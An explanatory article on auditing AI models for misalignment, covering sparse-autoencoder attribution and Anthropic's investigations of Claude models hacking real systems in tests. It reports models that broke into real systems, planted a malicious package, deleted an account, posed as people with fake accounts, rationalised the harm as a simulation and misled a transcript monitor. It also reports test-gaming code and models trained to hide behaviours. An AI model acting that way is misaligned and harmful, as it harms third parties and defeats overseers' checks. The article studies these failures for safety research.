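Anthropic's graph of the misreported tool result explained one number in one reply. In December 2025, OpenAI published a less laborious method that covers a whole answer but does not show the intermediate steps. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) estimated how strongly each sparse autoencoder feature (or "latent") pushed a model towards a bad answer rather than an acceptable one. Features chosen this way changed the model's behaviour more, on average, than features chosen for being more active in a misaligned model than in an aligned one.

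### Choosing features by their change in activity

OpenAI had used the older approach to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad examples in one narrow area starts behaving badly in many others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as car maintenance. When a user asked the trained model for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

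To find out what this training had changed inside the model, the team ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after it. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features at a middle layer and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen. Steering with every feature would have taken too much computation, so they steered with only the top 1,000. They then had a language model grade the answers and kept the ten features with the strongest effects.

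The strongest feature, "toxic persona", is active on speech by morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave better. It ranked tenth by rise in activity, and none of the nine features above it made the final ten. The other nine features in the final ten ranked between 31st and 573rd, six of them outside the top 100. The rise in activity was therefore useful for narrowing down the features, but it poorly predicted how important each one was.

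Training on bad health advice changes more than the model's motives. Features for medical topics or the style of the training examples may become more active without making the model malicious. A feature can also matter more after training without becoming more active, if later layers have learned to respond to it differently. Such a feature goes untested if its change in activation falls below the cut-off. Comparing activations also requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves.

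Sometimes the biggest change in activity does identify a cause. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* ranked features by how much their activity had fallen. The top-ranked feature, which is strongly active where the assistant's reply begins, was also the best for repairing the models, and amplifying it brought misalignment below 1% in all of them.

Other researchers have also chosen features by their change in activity. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) looked at features that became more active in misaligned versions of Llama and Qwen. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) cancelled out changes that came only from training on a particular subject, then took the 200 features whose activity rose most. Cancelling out those changes removes many irrelevant features, but a feature can be specific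 to the bad training and still have little effect on the answer.

### Estimating each feature's effect

The direct way to measure a feature's effect is to remove it and see whether the bad answer becomes less likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing define removal as setting the feature to its average level over a large range of prompts. If the answer becomes less likely, its loss, which is the negative logarithm of its probability, goes up. Removing each of about 2 million features for each of 70 answers would take about 140 million runs. They therefore estimate the change in loss for feature *i* at prompt token *t*:

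δ(i,t) = −(g(t) · d(i)) × ((a(t) − ā) · d(i))

Here a(t) is the model's activations at that token, ā is their average over many prompts, and d(i) is the feature's direction. The gradient g(t) measures how the loss changes when the activations change slightly. The first bracket is how much the loss changes per unit of the feature, and the second is how far the feature is above its average level. This first-order estimate assumes that the loss would keep changing at the same rate as the feature dropped to its average.

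The software averages the result over the tokens of the prompt. It repeats the calculation for an acceptable answer that the same model gave to the same prompt, subtracts one result from the other, and averages the difference over many pairs of answers.

An invented example shows what the subtraction does. Suppose a user asks about a medicine, and two features are active on the question.

| Feature | Level above average | Loss per unit, bad answer | Loss per unit, acceptable answer | Attribution, bad answer | Attribution, acceptable answer | Difference |
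|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Medicine" | 4.0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| "Contempt" | 1.0 | −0.30 | +0.10 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.40 |

The medicine feature is four times as far above its average as the contempt feature, but it supports both answers equally, so it does not affect their relative odds. Setting the contempt feature to its average would reduce the odds of the bad answer relative to the acceptable one by about a third.

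Each feature's level above average on the prompt is the same for both answers, because the model processes the prompt before it writes either of them. The difference in attribution therefore comes only from how strongly each answer's probability depends on the feature. The calculation leaves out features that become active only while the model is writing, so it could miss a cause that arises partway through an answer.

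The estimate is poor when the loss doesn't change at a steady rate as a feature's level changes. For example, if either of two features is enough to produce the bad answer, slightly reducing one may change almost nothing, so both could get low scores even though they matter together. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge this general limitation and mention refinements such as integrated gradients, which measure the gradient at several points between the current level and the baseline, but they use the simple version.

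### One step instead of a chain

On the Dallas prompt, latent attribution would give the Texas feature a single score for its effect on the answer. Unlike an attribution graph, it wouldn't show that Dallas had activated the feature, or which later features carried its influence to the output.

The single score has some advantages over a graph. It applies to a whole answer rather than one token, and it can be averaged over many prompts. It is also calculated on the original model, so it doesn't depend on how well a replacement model imitates the later layers. Because the gradient passes through the attention layers, the score includes a first-order estimate of how the feature affects what the model attends to. Graphs that hold attention fixed omit this effect.

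The formula can also detect a missing safeguard, which a standard graph omits by default. A feature linked to caution gets a positive score if it is less active than average and raising its activation would make the bad answer less likely.

### Inaccurate health advice and undesirable validation

In the first case study, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used a model that had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and become broadly misaligned. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts and took the 100 features with the largest differences in attribution. To get a rough idea of what each feature represents, they looked at the words closest to its direction. The top feature was close to "outrage" and the second to "murdering". Others in the top 15 were close to "fraudulent", "hacker" and "satan".

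They then suppressed each feature in the misaligned model and amplified it in a separate model with no misaligned behaviour, and GPT-5 graded the new answers. Many of the features moved behaviour in the expected direction by more than random features typically did. Fewer of the 100 features with the largest activity differences between the two models did so, and their average effect was smaller.

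The second case study concerned a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't explain how the model was trained or give examples of the beliefs. They used 148 pairs of answers. As in the first case study, more of the features chosen by attribution could reduce or increase the undesirable behavior, and their average effect was larger.

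The same feature ranked first by attribution in both studies, and it was the most effective feature in either list for producing each behaviour. Amplifying it raised misalignment by 53% (presumably percentage points, since the model started with no misaligned behaviour) and undesirable validation by 40%. The account doesn't give the feature's rank by activity difference, so it doesn't show that the older method would have missed it.

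Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. It promotes words such as "screaming", "unacceptable" and "revolt", and the texts that activate it most are long, emotionally charged political arguments. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model wrote aggressive and often violent rhetoric. This makes the link with misalignment easy to understand, but the link with validation is more surprising. Perhaps the feature represents going too far in general, which could include agreeing too enthusiastically with a user, but the experiments don't test this.

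The steering result also doesn't show that the feature accounts for everything the misaligned model does. A grader could mark violent rhetoric as misaligned even if it looked nothing like the harmful advice the model normally gave. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of such a mismatch in their earlier study. Each feature they amplified produced its own mix of bad behaviours, and none reproduced the mix in any of the fine-tuned models.

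### How much attribution improves on feature search

The case studies are good evidence that attribution gives investigators a better shortlist once they have examples of the problem. They are weaker evidence about why, because attribution used pairs of answers already labelled as bad or acceptable, whereas the activity ranking compared two models without those labels. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the labels. Comparing one model's activity as it wrote the bad and acceptable answers would help show how much the gradient adds.

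Steering is also an imperfect test of the method's main claim. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that the gradient alone is best for finding features that could produce an answer, while attribution is better for finding those that did. Amplifying a feature in another model tests only whether it could produce such an answer. Suppressing it in the misaligned model is more relevant, although a strong intervention can exaggerate a minor cause, as in the soup example. A closer check would set each of the top 100 features to its average, as the formula assumes, and measure the change in the loss. For the 70 answers in the first study, this would take only 7,000 runs.

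There may also be fewer separate causes than effective features. Wang and colleagues found that the directions of their ten strongest features overlapped more than those of random features. Because attribution assigns scores to directions, several overlapping features could all rank highly because of the same cause.

Activity differences have an important advantage for an auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong, because they don't require any bad answers. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad. The model still scored 0% on their misalignment test, so attribution would have had no bad answers to explain. Wang and colleagues also ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts designed to reveal misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were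 still in the top 100, though an auditor would have had to recognise them as important.

The methods therefore suit different stages of an audit. Changes in activity can provide leads before anyone has seen the model misbehave, and attribution can narrow down the causes afterwards. But narrowing down the causes was easier here than in many audits, because the bad behaviour was common enough to collect in pairs and a language model could recognise it.

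### What a full graph could add

Wang and colleagues suggest that understanding how these features interact may require studying circuits. The provocative feature would be a good place to start, since a graph could show what in a user's message activates it and whether it leads to harmful advice and undesirable validation through the same later features. If it does, a developer might fix both problems by weakening one connection. If the paths separate immediately, a repair for one problem might not fix the other. Latent attribution can't distinguish these possibilities, because it scores each feature on its own and combines all the paths from that feature to the answer.

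The investigator would still have to choose a token. The first token where the two answers differ is a natural choice, because the text before it is the same in both and a single graph could include both candidate tokens as outputs. This would work well if one answer began with a warning and the other with a reckless instruction, but it would reveal little if the answers diverged on "You" and "It" and differed in substance only several sentences later.

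A graph also couldn't fully explain why the model gave the bad answer one time and the acceptable one another. At the point where the two answers diverge, the model has processed the same text, and random sampling determines which word it writes next. The graph can explain only why the bad word was likely enough to be chosen.

### Later investigations at OpenAI

OpenAI doesn't appear to have reported using latent attribution in a later release or incident investigation. It did use a similar paired comparison to investigate its models' harmless but growing habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Researchers then took outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and outputs from the same training tasks that didn't, and compared their rewards rather than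 their features. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs that contained either word.

OpenAI removed that reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Latent attribution might have found a feature for playful language, but it couldn't have identified the reward the company needed to change.

The alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies on behavioural tests and on reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that this reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information than the previous model's, GPT-5.6 Sol. It says it is investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also stresses the need for auditing techniques that go beyond written reasoning.

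Latent attribution could be one of these techniques, and Astra's tests may have produced enough examples to try it. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for more severe misbehaviour, about as many as the misaligned answers in the health study. Researchers could rerun those tasks to find acceptable responses to pair with the flagged ones. But the flagged behaviour ranged from using a credential without permission to weakening a deployment safeguard, so an average over all 34 might not reveal a common cause.

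## What other pre-release and incident investigations relied on

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The investigators wanted to know whether the models understood what they were doing. A similar question had led Anthropic to trace the misreported tool result in Opus 4.6, but this time the investigators reported no attribution graphs. Most of their causal evidence came from editing the record of what a model had seen, rerunning the model from that point, and checking whether it still attacked. They also examined the internals of two of the models, but considered those results inconclusive on their own.

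Anthropic may have built attribution graphs that it didn't publish. But the assessment describes each method and its limitations, so a graph that affected the conclusions would probably have appeared there.

### Four break-ins

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model attacks a target machine to retrieve secret information, the flag. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available.

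The incident that most concerned Anthropic involved Claude Mythos 5, a model available only to selected organisations. The model read that a user of its simulated target would periodically install a Python package that nobody had registered, so it published malicious code under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security vendor's live database.

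An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down partway through the exercise, so it searched for the target on the public internet and broke into someone else's system. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account. The fourth incident, which Anthropic has examined less closely, involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that had tried to abandon the task.

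When Anthropic first disclosed three of these incidents on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures. Two of the models had called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, and Anthropic largely accepted that explanation. By September it thought the reasoning was biased and acknowledged that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements. Outsiders had also objected to the first account. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. One concerns a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, in which it blamed the misconfiguration and played down the possibility of misaligned goals.

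### Did Mythos 5 believe the internet was fake?

Mythos 5 might have sincerely believed it was in a simulation, known otherwise and written a cover story, or talked itself into the belief because that let it continue. Its written reasoning would look much the same in all three cases.

Anthropic's most informative test needed no access to the model's internals. The investigators showed each tool output from the incident, without the rest of the conversation, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

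The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the investigators asked the copies directly whether the evidence looked real, while the original model had to raise the question itself. This difference could explain the 27%, but it doesn't explain why the model called so many outputs simulated when a fresh copy would usually have called them real.

The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. It acknowledged this in up to about 88% of answers just after it committed to uploading the package, but almost never by the time it published the package. The rate rose from 13% to 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note that operators would not see.

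When the model admitted some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission and insisted that the environment was simulated in 56% of these cases, and stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%. This is good evidence that the model's stated confidence didn't simply follow the evidence. Whether it held a different belief internally is harder to determine, so the investigators used interpretability tools to examine that question.

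### The internal evidence

The other investigations mainly used natural language autoencoders and the template lens, or T-lens. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word, so it can detect a word such as "perhaps" that the model represents but doesn't write.

| Internal signal | Where the investigators looked | How often they found it | Comparison |
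|---|---|---|---|
| Words of uncertainty (T-lens) | Mythos 5's sentences calling the environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in matched text |
| "This is real" (autoencoder) | Mythos 5's actions where its reasoning called the environment simulated | 44 of 234 | None reported |
| Rationalisation (autoencoder) | Mythos 5's answers denying any harm | 103 of 2,430 | None reported |
| Rationalisation (autoencoder) | The research model's answers that it would not attack real targets, where it then carried on | 10 of 210 | No reliable signal in answers where it stopped |

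The second row is the most suggestive, because the surrounding text contained no doubts that the autoencoder could have copied. But it needs a comparison with runs in which the internet was simulated. One autoencoder text stated that a "real" payment page had loaded, but "real" might mean only that the page worked. If such descriptions were just as common in those runs, they would be weak evidence of what Mythos 5 believed.

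The rationalisation signals are even harder to interpret. In the answers denying harm, the model was arguing that its environment was simulated and would probably have continued the attack. Anthropic points out that an autoencoder that described the model as "building a justification for continuing" might only be describing the text. The comparison group in the last row helps, but it may be small. Of 225 answers in which the research model said it would not proceed against a real target, 210 went on with the task and 15 did not. If those 15 were the comparison group and had the same 5% rate of rationalisation, there would be a 48% chance of finding none.

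Unlike these tools, an attribution graph could test whether a hidden doubt had any effect. An investigator could build one for the word "simulated" in a sentence where the autoencoder suggested "real", then look for features representing a real network and trace what they contributed. If features for completing the task outweighed them, suppressing the task features should make the model more likely to write that the network was real. But the incident involved nearly 1,900 actions, and the graph would explain only how the model described its situation at one moment. That description may have had little to do with why it attacked.

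### Finding the cause by editing transcripts

To find out what drove the attacks, Anthropic edited the transcripts just before important decisions and reran the models many times.

| Model | What the investigators added | Outcome measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | Acted outside its test environment | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's scope, as the latest message | Stopped | 0% | 90% |
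| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped | 0% | 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Interacted with the real target | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner stating that access was not permitted | Interacted with the real target | 69% | 23% |
| Research model | A statement in its reasoning that the situation was real | Backed off within ten turns | 14% with a neutral statement | 100% |

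The first row makes it less important than it seemed whether Mythos 5 secretly suspected that its target was real. When the model was about to commit to its plan, signs of a real system increased how often it wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%, but it attacked just as often. A hidden suspicion would presumably have restrained it no more than a written one.

When the investigators added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued with its original route to uploading the package, though in 22% of runs it searched for a simulated way to do so. A developer might conclude that the model treats doubt about whether the harm is real as permission to proceed. The investigators obtained this evidence without identifying any internal features.

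Opus 4.7 had instead assumed that it could attack anything it could reach from the exercise. It already described its target as real, so more evidence of this changed almost nothing, while evidence that it lacked permission cut its activity by two thirds. Most of the remaining activity was reading pages or data. The experiment clearly distinguishes this explanation from the simulation theory. Anthropic reports no analysis of the model's internals for this incident.

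The research model eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped, which made it look more cautious. But when Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions gave it another 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But it might never have stopped if it kept following the same reasoning. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

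The same model abandoned the task in every rerun that started from the point where it had lost its target and gave it a way to quit without penalty. This result is useful to a developer because it suggests both a cause and a change to the test.

These experiments also have weaknesses. Edited tool outputs may look odd to a model, and a rerun that starts halfway through an attack inherits the earlier misbehaviour. Language models also graded most of the results. Anthropic says it trusts models' written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and is less certain about both reruns and interpretability. This ranking seems to undervalue reruns as evidence about causes. Anthropic had already had to withdraw one account that relied on what the models said about themselves, whereas reruns compare behaviour with and without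 a known change.

### The attempted attack on a GitHub project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access during a capture-the-flag exercise and switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

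In the most serious run, Mythos 5 wrongly treated a public GitHub project as part of the system it was meant to attack, and submitted malicious code to the project. When the maintainer rejected the code, the model created accounts that posed as other people and used them to vouch for the code. The maintainer refused again, and the session ran out of time.

Anthropic again looked for the cause by rerunning the transcript. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) gives the main results. When rerun from one point before the attack, the model went on to attack 83% of the time. When the investigators edited its notes to warn that it might harm real people, the rate fell to 13%. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of reruns, and explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised that to only 5%.

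Anthropic calls this effect momentum. After several steps, the model seemed to accept the plan as sound because of its own progress notes, and it then resisted contrary evidence. The PyPI incident fits the same pattern. The statement that stopped Mythos 5 there came before it had committed to its plan, and a reminder of the task's scope had much less effect after a few more turns. Showing how old notes override a new warning inside the model would require a graph that explains attention. Editing the notes showed more directly that they mattered.

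AISI (2026) published its own investigation on the same day. The journalist Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model often acknowledged the potential harm and attacked anyway. The behaviour was much stronger in Mythos 5 than in the three other models Anthropic ran from the same kind of starting point, which began the attack in 0% to 13% of reruns. But AISI also saw other models carry out unauthorised attacks of this type in simulations.

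### Awareness of being tested

Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two possible explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Evaluation awareness is hard to rule out from behaviour alone, because a model that recognises a test might behave well only during it.

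Concern that models can tell when they are being tested has grown over several releases. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at telling when researchers were testing it, and that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be more aware of tests than Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to find cases in which Opus 4.6 seemed to believe it was being evaluated but did not say so.

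In the hacking tests, however, recognising a simulation seems to make behaviour worse. Anthropic ran each model 150 times in a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run that Anthropic reviewed, the model had treated some part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as fake in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people it met as bots or actors.

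Test awareness could therefore distort the scores in either direction. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would be more dangerous outside it, while one that behaves worse when it concludes it is in a simulation might be safer outside, provided it could tell the difference, which Mythos 5 often couldn't. Anthropic reports that the two newer models were less likely to conclude that they were in a simulation, and less likely to act harmfully when they did. The second result suggests better training, though the rates also depend on how well an automated auditor provoked misbehaviour.

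To help settle the disagreement, researchers could rerun the exercise while suppressing the newer models' representations of being tested, as Anthropic did in its behavioural audits of Opus 4.6. Harmful actions should become more common if the models had behaved well because they suspected a test, and rarer if they had mostly misbehaved because they thought nothing was real. The experiment would require steering across many runs, with random directions as a control, and an attribution graph of one reply would add little.

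### What Anthropic knew before the incidents came to light

Anthropic had already reported part of the problem in the Mythos 5 system card. It described the model's behaviour as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly behind Mythos Preview's. It added that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was "aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time.

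That finding gave readers of the system card a reason to doubt Mythos 5's explanation, given in the first public account of the incidents, that it attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated. But the finding didn't show how reckless the model could be. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits didn't reveal misalignment of this severity, partly because it had never tested a hacking exercise that had no intended solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality. Tools that examine a model's internals couldn't have fully made up for this gap, because auditors can examine only the activations that their tests produce.

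### Searching the training for a root cause

What set off the attacks doesn't explain why Mythos 5 was so much worse than other Claude models. Anthropic looked for the reason in the training data and did not find a single root cause.

It did find milder versions of the behaviour. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by claiming that a website or application wasn't real. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox (an isolated test environment). The environments were in fact simulated, and flaws in some of them had made the intended solution impossible. The behaviour became less common over training, even though such environments could teach a model to assume that any strange environment is a simulation. If the rewards were teaching the behaviour, one would expect it to become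 more common.

Before release, Anthropic also compared two ways of continuing the training. It had developed tasks that the model could not complete legitimately, and it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within normal variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version.

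Anthropic later took a checkpoint from midway through training and continued training from it with a larger set of these tasks. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the checkpoint had averaged about 5.2. The new version averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers leaving out the early tasks a mistake.

This is the best evidence in the investigation about how to repair the model. It shows that a particular kind of training reduces biased reasoning, but not what caused that reasoning. Attribution graphs of the model's two versions at the same decision might show what the extra training changed, for instance whether it strengthened a path from "the task is impossible" to stopping. A developer could then check whether the model learned a general rule or only a response to tasks like those in its training.

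### A monitor misled by written reasoning

The incidents also exposed a weakness in reading a model's reasoning to catch misconduct. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, part of its published safety case, describes a monitor in which Opus 4.8 reads transcripts and a second stage filters what it flags. The monitor is mainly meant to catch catastrophic sabotage, but it should also catch unusual recklessness. The evidence in this part of the safety case is text, so misreading it matters more than any result about features.

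When Anthropic ran the monitor on the PyPI transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's repeated claims that the internet was simulated had led the monitor to treat it as simulated too. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The research model's reasoning had the opposite effect, since the monitor would probably have missed that incident if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it.

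Hiding the reasoning would therefore fix one case but lose the other. A monitor could read the transcript with and without the reasoning and flag disagreements, which requires no interpretability. It could also compare the text with the model's activations and raise an alarm when the text describes a simulation but the activations suggest a real system. The autoencoder signals appeared at 44 of Mythos 5's actions, so this alarm could have gone off many times during the incident. Its usability depends on how often it would go off in harmless sessions, which Anthropic has not published.

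Anthropic built newer blocking monitors to detect attempts to escape a test environment, and they reliably caught the incidents when Anthropic tested them afterwards. According to thezvi's summary, METR, an outside reviewer, questioned the risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. METR is also investigating the four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's staff.

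### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted towards this kind of work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's earlier focus as a long-term attempt to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. Attribution graphs came out of that programme, and Jack Lindsey was a lead author of the first large study to use them. Over the past year, the team has focused more on research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now works on monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

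Written reasoning may be becoming less informative to auditors, because as models do more work internally, more of the steps that matter could be missing from the text. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and points to the drop in monitorability that OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra. METR found that older models rarely used a complicated clue without showing it in their text, but these newer results make that finding less reassuring.

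This strengthens the case for tracing in principle, but monitoring has to cover enormous numbers of tokens. Anthropic's search for further incidents began with about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. A method that checks activations directly could conceivably run on a large share of these, but tracing takes far too much work.

The other main reason is the demand for investigations after something has gone wrong. Lindsey says these often depend on what a model was "thinking" or which parts of its context drove its decision. He calls both natural questions for interpretability, and his examples include the two hacking investigations. In the PyPI incident, though, interpretability helped only weakly, mainly with the first question, and investigators answered most of the second with reruns. Tracing is more useful when investigators can't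 edit the suspected cause out of the context, either because it is spread through a long conversation or because it is something the model learned during training.

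## Tests that compare auditing tools with one another

The hacking investigations show which tools Anthropic's researchers reported using, but not whether attribution graphs would have helped. To find out, researchers would have to give similar auditors different tools to examine the same models, and know the right answers in advance. Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators have published several such comparisons since July 2025, but they don't report giving auditors attribution graphs in any of them. They did test other ways of looking inside a model, and the results suggest what an attribution graph would have to add.

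### The same hidden goal with different tools

Because AI agents can play the same auditing game repeatedly, researchers can compare how often they win with and without a tool. In July 2025, Anthropic's researchers had agents audit the Claude Haiku model that exploits reward-model biases. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, training-data search and interpretability tools found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent.

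Another of their agents held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of the ten behaviours implanted in test models. It needed no access to the models' internals, but a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

In the July 2025 work, a sparse autoencoder helped only if its training text included the invented documents about the Oxford study, so using it may have been little more than an indirect way to search those documents. For their benchmark in May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on generic text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 various combinations of tools and asked it to find the root cause of the Haiku model's behaviour.

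Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs when they had the natural language autoencoder. Without it, they succeeded in under 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. An internal tool can therefore help agents find things they would rarely find through conversation.

The set-up favoured this tool in two ways, however. First, the autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model biases. Output from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and a blind auditor wouldn't have known which layer to choose. Second, to win, an agent had to show that the model knew about its biases as a documented phenomenon, and the team had extended the grading rules to credit evidence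 from inside the model. This scoring seems fair, but it favours a tool that puts such knowledge into words. The natural language autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of individual behaviours that agents found.

### Prompting against reading activations

Results from one model may not apply to others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half the versions learned their behaviour from written descriptions and half from example conversations. They then trained all the versions not to confess, using a milder method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every version 16 times with each tool. An audit succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

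| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with a second model writing the openings | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
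| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work entirely through text and don't require the model's weights. They require more control than an ordinary chat window offers, because the auditor has to decide where each speaker's turn begins. Without a second model to write varied prompts, the same techniques did no better than chat.

The five internal tools included a sparse autoencoder, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. They helped most on the models that were already easiest to audit, which had learned from written descriptions and received the milder concealment training. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training. The hardest models to audit had learned from examples and received the stronger training, and no tool of any kind beat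 chat by more than 2.1 points on them. Each success rate for these hardest models comes from 224 runs, so a difference of that size could easily be chance.

The comparison between prompting and internal tools wasn't quite even. An agent could give the prompt-writing model a hint about what to look for, but the sparse autoencoder and the oracles read activations from 50 generic prompts, not from replies the agent had found suspicious. So some of the gap in results may reflect how the team set up the tools.

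Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that prompting did better. They trained one kind of model to give hints about a secret word, another to follow an encoded instruction, and a third to answer as if it knew the user's gender. They also trained all three to deny this knowledge. A small language model then tried to guess the secret from a single exchange and the output of one tool.

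In exchanges meant to make the model confess, the most effective methods were to begin its reply with words such as "My secret is" or to have it write the user's message. The auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time with these methods on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into likely next words, helped less, and almost no method worked on the secret word.

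Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so the secret is often absent from the activations. An attribution graph of the refusal would often lack it too. An auditor would do better to trace a reply that depends on the secret, such as a hint about a secret word.

An earlier draft of the paper made internal tools look unrealistically effective on the secret word. The team had trained the model without unrelated conversations, which biased its activations towards the secret. The revised training data contained ten unrelated samples for every sample that introduced the secret. Other tests with planted secrets could overrate internal tools in the same way unless their designers also mix in unrelated samples.

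### Why a good tool may not help an automated auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without helping their agent to reach the right answer. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool, as in two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation. In other cases, it followed false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

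An agent can have accurate evidence and still fail to form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for this kind of cheating, which an experienced programmer might have thought of immediately.

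More access can make an agent do worse. In the benchmark that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran, agents did better with only the text from the Haiku model's initial training, which included the invented documents, than with all of its training data. The agents seemed to assume that misalignment came from later training stages, so they mostly searched there.

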